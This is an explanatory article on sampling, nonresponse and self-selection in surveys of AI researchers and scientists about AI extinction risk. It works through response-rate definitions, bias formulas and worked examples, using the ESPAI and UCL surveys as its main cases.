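# Sampling, nonresponse and self-selection in surveys of scientists about AI risk

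## Whose opinions are these surveys meant to report?

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the technology's future since at least 2009, and several surveys include a question on whether AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The best-known result is that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the organisation AI Impacts runs among people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

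The actual finding is narrower. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article in Scientific American, correctly reports that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Extending that result to "half of AI researchers" assumes that respondents think like the people who ignored the invitation, and that the invited authors think like AI researchers in general. Citing it as what "scientists" believe also assumes that physicists and biologists share the views of machine-learning authors. These assumptions might be true, but the headline number doesn't establish them.

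People on every side of the argument treat the opinions of survey respondents as those of AI researchers in general. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not", based on a University College London (UCL) survey whose analysed answers came from about 4% of the people invited. In November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half "of those questioned" in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development, but the article's headline was *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

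### From the people who answered to the people invited

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The list from which a survey team invites people is called a *sampling frame*. AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. About 3,270 people opened the survey, and 2,778 answered at least one question.

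*Unit nonresponse* means that an invited person does not take the survey. Among people invited at working addresses, 15,681 did not take it, including 492 who opened the questionnaire but answered nothing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined his invitation after reading the questions, objecting that many of them presupposed an existential-risk perspective. His refusal is also an example of *self-selection*, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part, for reasons that may be related to the opinions the survey team wants to measure.

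*Item nonresponse* occurs when a respondent skips a question or leaves the questionnaire before reaching it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at UCL analysed questionnaires from 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered the open question about what worried them most and 542 left it blank.

In 2023, ESPAI's survey software randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction, as AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ*. That is why only 1,321 people, fewer than half of the respondents, answered the most general version. Readers sometimes mistake this for item nonresponse. Because the versions were assigned at random, the smaller number makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it towards the worried or the unworried.

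### From the people invited to AI researchers

The *target population* is the group whose opinions the survey team wants to describe. For most of these surveys, it is "AI researchers". O’Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. They included everyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. This gave them 165,226 authors, more than seven times as many as AI Impacts collected. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, but the two teams also defined "AI researcher" differently.

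*Coverage error* arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population or includes people outside it. ESPAI's frame omits engineers who train large models at companies but did not publish at any of the six venues in 2022. In practice, it also omits the 8% of authors whose addresses AI Impacts could not find. The arXiv frame also includes people outside the target population, such as those from other sciences who once applied an AI method, and 32 of the UCL respondents said their job did not involve AI at all.

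A team can choose whom to invite from its frame in several ways. In a *probability sample*, everyone on the frame has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. ESPAI's 2022 round qualifies because AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. The UCL invitation list, a random draw of 99,516 names, also qualifies, although O'Donovan and colleagues call their approach purposive convenience sampling. That label describes their choice of arXiv better than it describes the draw. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, which makes that round an *attempted census* of its frame. Random selection and a full census protect against bias only at the invitation stage, because the people invited then decide for themselves whether to respond.

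An *opt-in survey* lacks even the first protection, because its respondents volunteer through an open link, an advertisement or a panel they joined themselves. A questionnaire for the audience of a public event is similar. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the audience's average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI authors. Self-selection probably explains a good part of the gap, but the organisers had also changed the wording and answer format, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

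### What a response rate counts

The *response rate* is the share of eligible invited people who answer. For a long time, there were almost as many ways to calculate it as there were researchers, according to the *Response Rates Overview* (2022) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey methodologists. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) now sets out six versions, numbered RR1 to RR6.

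AAPOR's response rates differ partly in which questionnaires they count as responses. RR1, RR3 and RR5 count only complete questionnaires, while RR2, RR4 and RR6 also count partial ones. The survey team should set the boundary between complete and partial before it collects data. In one of AAPOR's examples, a respondent who answers more than 80% of the questions has completed the survey, one who answers between 50% and 80% is a partial case, and one who answers fewer has broken off. AAPOR classes break-offs with refusals.

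AAPOR's response rates also differ in how they treat people whose eligibility nobody could establish. RR1 and RR2 keep all of them in the denominator, which gives the lowest rates. RR3 and RR4 keep only the share estimated to be eligible, and the survey team has to justify the estimate. RR5 and RR6 drop them all, which AAPOR allows only if there are no such people or it is reasonable to assume that none of them was eligible. AAPOR considers it unacceptable to say only that "the response rate is X", because the same survey can yield several values of X.

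ESPAI and the UCL survey illustrate the problem. Grace and colleagues report 15% for 2023, which counts everyone who answered at least one question and leaves out the 1,607 addresses that bounced. But an author with a dead email address is still an author, and AAPOR treats undeliverable mail to a named person as a failure to locate that person. O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% and label it RR6. Their figure matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, and many of those may have broken off too early to count as partial answers under a rule like AAPOR's. AI Impacts, comparing the two surveys, sets its own 15% beside 4% for UCL, a figure that counts only the questionnaires UCL kept for analysis. Dividing by every address each team wrote to puts them on the same footing:

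| | ESPAI 2023 (20,066 addresses) | UCL 2024 (99,516 addresses) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Kept for analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's figure is higher than UCL's in every row. It is a little over twice UCL's for people who started or finished the questionnaire, and more than three times UCL's only in the last row, where the exclusion of some finished questionnaires lowers UCL's figure.

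A higher response rate does not guarantee a more accurate result. AAPOR warns that the rate alone cannot show whether a survey has nonresponse error, or how much. It rejects the term "response rate" for opt-in surveys. If nobody knows how many people saw the link, the rate has no denominator. When the number of people invited from an opt-in panel is known, some practitioners call the result a "participation rate", which AAPOR advises readers to interpret cautiously.

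### The main surveys

Several teams besides AI Impacts have surveyed AI authors and academics. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to NeurIPS and ICML authors. They also describe the NLP Community Metasurvey of computational linguistics researchers, a Generation Lab poll of computer science professors, and a forecasting tournament in which Karger and colleagues questioned experts and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate). O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of AAAI members, one of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, and one of "AI experts" by the Pew Research Center. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which one panel answers questions over several rounds. It admitted people with at least two years in a relevant role, including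 posts at AI governance or safety organisations, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk.

Surveys of scientists in general have mostly covered the use of AI in scientific work rather than AI risk. *Nature* polled researchers in 2026 about using AI tools in their work (*Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals*; Daily Caller News Foundation, *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*). An earlier *Nature* poll, summarised by Library Learning Space (2025), was about AI in writing papers. The publisher Wiley asked researchers in more than 70 countries about their use of AI (The Decoder, *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*). SciPinion's *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026) is part of a yearly series on AI's role in scientists' own fields, and Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by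 Academic Biomedical Researchers* (2024) covers uptake of the tools in one discipline.

| Survey | Population | Source of names | Invited | Answered | Payment | Asked about extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2021 papers, random half of authors | About 4,300 | 738 | – | Yes |
| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Authors at six AI venues | 2022 papers, all reachable authors | 20,066 | 2,778 | $50 | Yes |
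| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2018 papers | 2,652 | 524 | – | Yes, as an example of an extremely bad outcome |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 6,323 computational linguistics authors | – | – | 327 | – | Catastrophe as bad as nuclear war |
| Generation Lab, 2023 | Computer science professors | – | – | 216 | – | General optimism |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | Superforecasters and risk experts | – | – | 88 and 74 | – | Yes |
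| UCL, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | AI researchers | arXiv papers, random draw | 99,516 | 5,318 finished | None | Open question on worries |
| Bao and colleagues | AI scientists | Web of Science, corresponding authors | About 29,000 | 2,352 | – | Perceived risks and benefits |
| AAAI | AAAI members | – | – | 475 | – | Research priorities, routes to general AI |
| Pew Research Center | "AI experts" | – | – | 1,013 | – | Effects on society, regulation |
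| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | AI risk experts | Screening questions at entry | – | 272 | – | Severity scale up to "catastrophic" |
| *Nature*, 2026 (Daily Caller News Foundation) | Scientists | – | – | 1,907 | – | AI tools in research |
| *Nature*, 2025 (Library Learning Space) | Researchers | – | – | About 5,000 | – | AI in writing papers |
| Wiley (The Decoder) | Researchers in all fields | – | – | Nearly 5,000 | – | AI tools in research |

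The two approximate invitation counts follow from published response rates, 17% for ESPAI in 2022 and 8% for Bao and colleagues.

### From AI researchers to scientists

The last column splits the surveys by population. The teams that asked directly about extinction mostly sampled machine-learning authors, while the polls of scientists in general covered chatbots, manuscripts and data analysis. The survey by Karger and colleagues is a partial exception because its experts included specialists in nuclear and biological risk. However, people who study catastrophes professionally are not typical physicists or biologists.

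A physicist who had never published at an AI venue could not have been invited to ESPAI. *Weighting*, which counts some respondents' answers more than others' so that a sample matches its population, can't correct for this because it needs at least a few such physicists among the respondents. The arXiv frame does include scientists from other fields, but only those who had written papers that used or studied AI. Of the UCL respondents, 95% said that their job involved AI "mostly" or "somewhat". A psychologist in that frame is therefore more involved with AI than most psychologists are, which could shape their opinion of it.

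Distance from the technology may also matter. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one stage removed. If that holds for AI, scientists in neighbouring fields might be more confident than machine-learning researchers, whether they think the risk is high or low. Bao and colleagues found that 20.6% of AI scientists had a clearly positive view of AI, compared with 4.4% of the public. Other scientists could fall between the two groups or outside them. A biologist may know more than a machine-learning author about how hard it is to make a dangerous pathogen, but less about what the next models will be able to do, and it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower the biologist's estimate of the probability of extinction.

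Polls about AI tools don't show what scientists think about extinction risk either. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that 63% of respondents to *Nature*'s 2026 poll said the risks of using AI tools to help analyse data and scientific literature outweighed any benefits. A chemist can hold that view because language models invent references and still think human extinction from AI absurd, while another can use the same models every day and fear that AI will cause extinction.

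## How far can missing answers change a result?

Suppose a survey team invites 1,000 AI researchers and 150 answer. Of those 150, 60 give at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, so the team reports that 40% of its respondents are "concerned". These numbers are close to ESPAI's in 2023, when 15% answered and 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a chance that high. Nobody knows what the other 850 think, and they outnumber the respondents by almost six to one.

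### Two formulas for nonresponse bias

*Nonresponse bias* is the difference between respondents' average answer and the average if everyone invited had responded. The definition also covers shares, because the share of people who are concerned is the average when each concerned person is scored 1 and everyone else 0.

The simpler formula splits the invited people into those who answered and those who didn't. If r is the response rate, then

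everyone's mean = r × respondents' mean + (1 − r) × nonrespondents' mean

Subtracting this from the respondents' mean leaves

**bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)**

With a response rate of 15%, the bias is 85% of the gap between respondents and nonrespondents. If 40% of respondents but only 30% of nonrespondents are concerned, the gap is 10 points, the bias is 8.5 points and the true share is 31.5%. If 40% of nonrespondents are concerned too, there is no bias, even though 85% of the answers are missing.

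The other formula starts from each person's *response propensity*, the probability that he or she answers if invited. Someone with a propensity of 0.3 is twice as likely to appear among the respondents as someone with a propensity of 0.15. On average, then, the respondents' mean is roughly everyone's mean opinion with each person counted in proportion to propensity. Writing p for propensity and y for opinion, that is mean(p × y) ÷ mean(p). Subtracting the true mean, mean(y), gives

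bias ≈ [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] ÷ mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of p and y, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. So

**bias ≈ covariance of propensity and opinion ÷ mean propensity**

The covariance between concern and the likelihood of answering is positive if concerned people are more likely to answer and negative if they are less likely to. *Against All Odds*, an article on probability samples and falling response rates, cites Bethlehem (1988) for this result and notes that a low response rate causes no bias when the covariance is zero, as it would be if everyone were equally likely to answer.

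The mean propensity is the expected response rate. Because the covariance is divided by this rate, the same covariance produces four times as much bias at a 15% response rate as at 60%. A low response rate can therefore allow a large bias, but only if people's likelihood of answering is related to their opinions.

Raising the response rate can increase the error. Suppose 25% of the 1,000 researchers are concerned, and that 24% of them answer compared with 12% of the rest. The overall response rate is 15%, and 40% of respondents are concerned, which is 15 points too high. The team then sends reminders that appeal mostly to people who care about the subject, and the two response rates rise to 60% and 20%. The overall response rate has doubled to 30%, but half of the respondents are now concerned, so the error has grown to 25 points.

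### Do surveys with low response rates have more bias?

To measure nonresponse bias, researchers need to know something about the people who didn't answer. If the sampling frame lists everyone's age, for example, they can compare the respondents' average age with the average for the whole list. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, pooled 59 methodological studies that used various designs to estimate the bias in particular survey results. According to *Against All Odds*, this meta-analysis and an earlier one by Groves found that the nonresponse rate was not a good indicator of a survey's overall or average bias. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008) reached the same conclusion in *Issues Facing the Field* and complained that survey researchers and the public had learned to rely on response rates anyway.

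*Against All Odds* also cites a less reassuring later study, a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers in which Cornesse and Bosnjak found that higher response rates were associated with less bias. This conflicts with the earlier evidence, but AAPOR's warning against judging a survey by its response rate alone still holds, because the covariance between responding and the answer can differ for each question in the same survey. Whether people answer ESPAI might be unrelated to when they expect machines to outperform human workers but related to how likely they think extinction is.

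### The range with no assumptions

If none of the 850 nonrespondents are concerned, the true share is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If all of them are, it is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. The true share must lie between these *worst-case bounds*, whatever the nonrespondents think.

The range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't answer, here 85 percentage points. Inviting 20,000 researchers instead of 1,000 would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same.

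Even a high response rate leaves a wide range of possible results. In a forum discussion of ESPAI, under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the commenter lilly argued that bias was impossible to rule out with a response rate of 15%, and pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60%. If 60% of the invited researchers had answered, and 40% of those had been concerned, the true share of concerned researchers among all those invited could still be anything from 24% to 64%.

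Few people would believe either end of the 6%–91% range. For the true figure to be 6%, every concerned researcher must have answered the survey, along with fewer than one in ten of the others. For it to be 91%, every unconcerned researcher must have answered, along with about one in fifteen of the concerned. Ruling out these extremes still takes a judgement about who answers surveys, which can't be drawn from the 150 questionnaires.

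### If concerned people are k times as likely to answer

That judgement can take the form of a single number. Suppose a concerned person is k times as likely to answer as an unconcerned one. Let s be the true share who are concerned and u the propensity of an unconcerned person, so that a concerned person's propensity is k × u. Among everyone invited, the proportion who are concerned and answer is s × k × u, and the proportion who are unconcerned and answer is (1 − s) × u. The survey found these two groups in the ratio 40 to 60, so

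0.4 ÷ 0.6 = k × s ÷ (1 − s)

The propensity u has cancelled out. Solving for s gives

**true share = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6k)**

| k | True share | Concerned people who answer | Others who answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/2 | 57% | 10.5% | 21% |

The last two columns assume the 15% response rate, but the true share does not depend on it. At any response rate, a k of 2 turns a true 25% into a reported 40%. A high response rate helps by limiting how large k can be. If 60% of people answer and 40% of those who answer are concerned, k can't exceed about 2.1, because at that value every concerned person has answered. At a 15% response rate, k could in principle be more than 10.

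The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar calculation in reply to lilly's comment. He estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share giving a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad would be 20% instead of 40%. The exact figure is 18%. He considered a threefold effect "implausibly large" and said that even a twofold one would surprise him, partly because many things influence whether someone answers a survey, and they can't all have large effects. Some statisticians call this the piranha problem. His starting guess was a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction, roughly as large as the biggest differences in response between demographic groups in the survey. He said this would put the true share at 30% or 50%, and the table confirms it.

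Christiano said he didn't have much evidence on the size of the effect, but the calculation makes the disagreement easier to state. A critic who believes that fewer than 10% of AI researchers are concerned has to believe that k is greater than 6, meaning that at least 60% of concerned researchers answered the survey and at most 10% of the others did. A critic who believes that the true share is nearer 30% than 40% needs a k of only 1.5.

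### Why thousands of answers may be worth 71

Survey reports often present a large sample as a safeguard. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much protection it gives. His formula follows from the covariance formula above. Replace each person's propensity with what the person actually did, 1 for answering and 0 for not answering. If f is the fraction who answered, the error in the respondents' mean is exactly the covariance of answering and opinion divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a column of ones and zeros is √(f × (1 − f)). Substituting this gives

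**error = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of opinion**

The correlation, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is between whether people answer and what they think, across the whole population. The middle factor depends only on the fraction of people who answered. The standard deviation measures how much people disagree. If everyone held the same opinion, any group of respondents would give the correct average. The formula requires no assumptions about probability and holds however people came to answer, but it does require that they report their real opinions.

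A correlation of 0.05 between being concerned and answering, which most researchers would dismiss as trivial, produces an error of nearly 6 percentage points when 15% of people answer and roughly a third are concerned. The middle factor is then √(0.85 ÷ 0.15), or 2.38, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no opinion is about 0.47, and the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.47. A reported 40% would therefore correspond to a true share of about 34%. The difference in response rates looks just as trivial, with 17.5% of concerned researchers answering compared with 13.7% of the others, a k of less than 1.3.

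Meng then asks how large a simple random sample, drawn by lottery and answered by everyone selected, would have the same average squared error. This is the *effective sample size*, and it is at most

f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ correlation²

In the example, this is 0.176 ÷ 0.0025, or about 71. The expression doesn't include the number of people who answered. If 2,778 people answer, the usual calculation gives a margin of error of about 2 points, so the team would report a range of 38% to 42% and miss the true value of 34%. A simple random sample of 71 would be no more accurate on average, but its margin of about 11 points would make the uncertainty clear. Collecting more answers at the same response rate and the same correlation only narrows the interval around the wrong number, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

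The correlation of 0.05 is smaller than most correlations in social science, but it is large compared with what chance produces. In a simple random sample, the typical correlation is about 1 ÷ √N, where N is the population size. For the 18,459 authors whom AI Impacts could reach in 2023, that is about 0.007. Meng argues that random selection keeps the correlation this low for any question, but that nothing keeps it low once people choose whether to answer.

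Researchers cannot calculate the correlation from the survey alone, because the data include only people who answered. They also need the true result from another source. Meng compared how people in a large political survey said they would vote in the 2016 US presidential election with the actual result. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters, meaning that they were very slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

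When only 1% of a population answers and opinion splits evenly, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1, even if every respondent is on the same side. Correlations from surveys with very different response rates therefore aren't directly comparable, and comparing them doesn't show that 0.05 is ten times too pessimistic for a survey of AI researchers. The ratio k is better for applying what one survey shows to another.

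### When the truth was available: vaccine surveys

Surveys of what AI researchers think about extinction can never be checked against an official record. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared the CDC's count with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a vaccine.

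The largest survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 answers a week. In May 2021 it overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points compared with the CDC's count. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 answers every two weeks, was 14 points too high. A panel by the polling firm Ipsos for the news outlet Axios had only about 1,000 answers per round but was about 4 points off, and its 95% confidence intervals included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the 250,000 weekly Facebook answers had an effective sample size of less than 10. The CDC's count also had errors, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook estimate would still be 14 to 20 points too high.

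The Ipsos panel did better because Ipsos recruited its members by post from a random sample of addresses and gave internet access to those who had none. The Facebook survey also invited people at random, but only from Facebook's active users, and even after weighting, its share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low. Weighting for education was not enough to fix the problem, since the Census Bureau did weight for both education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

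These errors came from coverage and weighting as well as nonresponse, so they don't directly measure how much more willing vaccinated people were to answer. But around 60% of American adults had received a first dose by mid-May, and for the Facebook data to show 77%, a vaccinated adult must have been a little over twice as likely as an unvaccinated one to end up in it, even after weighting. Christiano doubted that an opinion could be associated with a twofold difference in response. A difference of that size did occur for vaccination, and it didn't require anyone to refuse because of their views on vaccines. Education and other traits that affect both vaccination and survey-taking could have produced much of it.

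Comparisons over time can also be misleading, because a survey's bias can change. Christiano suggested that nonresponse interferes less with these comparisons than with the level of concern at any one moment, which is true if the bias stays constant. In the two large vaccine surveys, the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points in May, so they overstated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. The Facebook survey's ranking of states was also unreliable in March, when it agreed only loosely with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31), although the agreement was much better by May.

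A small survey can also be inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* covers India between May and September 2021. A survey with a median of 25,000 answers a week overestimated vaccine uptake there by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey about a tenth of the size overestimated it by 14 points.

### Medians, means and shares

This section has so far dealt with the share of people above a threshold, but ESPAI's most quoted figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the most general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The version about humans being unable to control AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, and the version limited to the next 100 years had a median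 of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

A made-up example shows how selection affects each figure. Suppose 100 people respond in a similar pattern, with 35 answering 1%, 25 answering exactly 5%, 20 answering 10%, 10 answering 30% and 10 answering 80%. The first row below gives the survey's results. Each other row gives the results if everyone invited had answered, assuming the group named in that row was more or less likely to respond than the rest.

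| Who was more or less likely to answer | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 14.6% | 40% |
| People at 10% or more, twice as likely | 5% | 10.1% | 25% |
| People at 10% or more, three times as likely | 5% | 8.1% | 18% |
| People at 10% or more, half as likely | 10% | 19.7% | 57% |
| People at 5% or more, twice as likely | 1% | 11.1% | 30% |
| People at 80%, twice as likely | 5% | 11.2% | 37% |

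The share shifts gradually with every change in who answers, and it counts a concerned person the same whether they say 10% or 80%. The mean depends heavily on the highest answers. The 10 respondents who say 80% contribute 8 of its 14.6 points. If they alone were twice as likely to respond, the mean would be more than 3 points too high and the share about 3 points too high, but the median would not change. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents who enter 0% or 1% may really mean a tiny fraction of a percent, but correcting all of those answers would barely change the mean.

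As the assumed gap in response rates grows, the median stays the same and then jumps. In the invented data, 25 people answer exactly 5%, so the midpoint of the ranked answers can shift a long way and still fall on one of them. People who would say 10% or more would have to be over four times as likely to respond as everyone else before the true median fell to 1%. If the likelier responders are instead everyone who would say 5% or more, a ratio of just under 1.9 is enough. A stable median is therefore weak evidence that selection is small, because it can stay at 5% while the share giving at least 10% drops by half.

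Meng's formula covers both the mean and the share, since a share is a kind of average. He says that extending his index to estimators other than averages is an open problem. For a median, the practical workaround is to take the share who give at least the median value and find when that share falls below half.

AI Impacts uses the cluster of answers at 5% to address a worry about people who dropped out partway through. Even if the least concerned 5% of respondents had left early, and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the true median would be what now appears as the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. This argument works for dropouts because there were so few, but it doesn't extend to the 85% of invited researchers who never took the survey. When fewer than half of the people invited answer, the worst-case bounds for a median run from 0% to 100%, because the missing answers are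 numerous enough to put the median anywhere in that range.

The k-times calculation gives a more useful test. On ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The true share would be below half if people with that opinion were more than 1.37 times as likely to answer as everyone else. At Christiano's ratio of 1.5, it would be 48%, and the claim that "half of AI researchers" see at least a 5% chance would be narrowly false.

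## Did the people who answered skew the AI Impacts surveys?

Nobody can directly observe whether researchers concerned about AI risk were more likely than their colleagues to answer ESPAI. But AI Impacts has published a lot about how it recruited people and who they were, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, uses this material to argue that any bias is small.

### How AI Impacts recruits respondents

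*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round. The researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, offered to pay them, and did not mention the survey's content or goals in the invitation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the second round, which surveyed people who had published at the same two conferences.

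| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Invited | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) |
| Answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Finished, as a share of those who answered | – | 73% | 95% |

In 2023, most authors received an advance email on 10 October and the invitation on 15 October. Four reminders followed before the survey closed on 24 October. The team invited questions in the advance email and discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. Grace and colleagues estimate that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward, which is nearly $190 an hour at the median time.

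AI Impacts decided to offer participants $50 after an experiment. It put the email addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. After four days, the group offered money had responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it listed some of the team's names and affiliations (the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts) and linked to earlier rounds of the survey.

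Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 online surveys. The median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. ESPAI's rate is therefore respectable for a survey of its size, but this comparison doesn't show whether the people who answered were unusually worried.

Grace also ran a round in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts said the results were "coming soon", but it had apparently not published them by early December 2026. The newest available ESPAI answers are therefore three years old.

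### What respondents said about extinction

ESPAI mentions extinction in two places. One question, which goes to every respondent, is about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

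Near the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of three direct questions. The general version is about how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covers only cases where this results from human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third, added in 2023, covers only the next 100 years.

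| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Through inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
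| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

If concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the resulting gap would be smaller than the 13-point spread between the 2023 shares.

The answers are not fully coherent either. Respondents gave higher probabilities to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, which can't be right because the first is only one way the second could happen. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, or that an event may seem more probable when it is described with a specific story. Noise is a poor explanation for the larger 2023 samples, where the difference between the two means is more than two and a half times its standard error.

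The long-run question produced a much lower mean than the general extinction question, even though respondents to the long-run question had to assume that the technology would exist. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably limited extreme answers. Grace also acknowledges that none of the questions isolates literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments.

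### Who was missing in 2023

To learn who had not answered, the team drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked them up in public sources. They compared the two samples by gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether each person worked in industry or academia. Four groups answered less often than others.

| Group | Relative participation | Opinions of the group's members who answered |
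|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Median of 5% for extinction, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 57.8% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% for extinction, against 5% in Europe and North America |

The percentages for industry and women compare each group's share of respondents with its share of nonrespondents. The other two compare each group's response rate with the overall rate. At a 15% response rate, the two methods give results only a few percentage points apart.

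Correcting for an underrepresented group changes the overall result by the size of the shortfall multiplied by the difference in opinion between that group and everyone else. If a fifth of the 2023 respondents worked in industry, as in 2016, then industry researchers made up about 31% of the people invited, a shortfall of 11 points. Suppose they were 10 points more or less likely than academics to give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Correcting for the shortfall would then move the overall share giving that answer by about 1 point. We can't tell the direction from the equal medians, because two groups with the same median can have quite different shares giving at least 10%.

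Women were only about one in ten of those invited, so their share of the sample was only about 3 points too low. Even if women were 20 points less likely than men to be concerned, correcting for this would lower the overall share of concerned respondents by just 0.6 points. The estimate of women's response rate relative to men's is imprecise, because the two samples probably contained only about 25 and 60 women. Women could have responded less than half as often as men, or equally often.

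The shortage of highly cited authors matters even less. If every invited author had at least 1,000 citations and answered as that group did, the share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would rise only from 57.8% to 59.0%.

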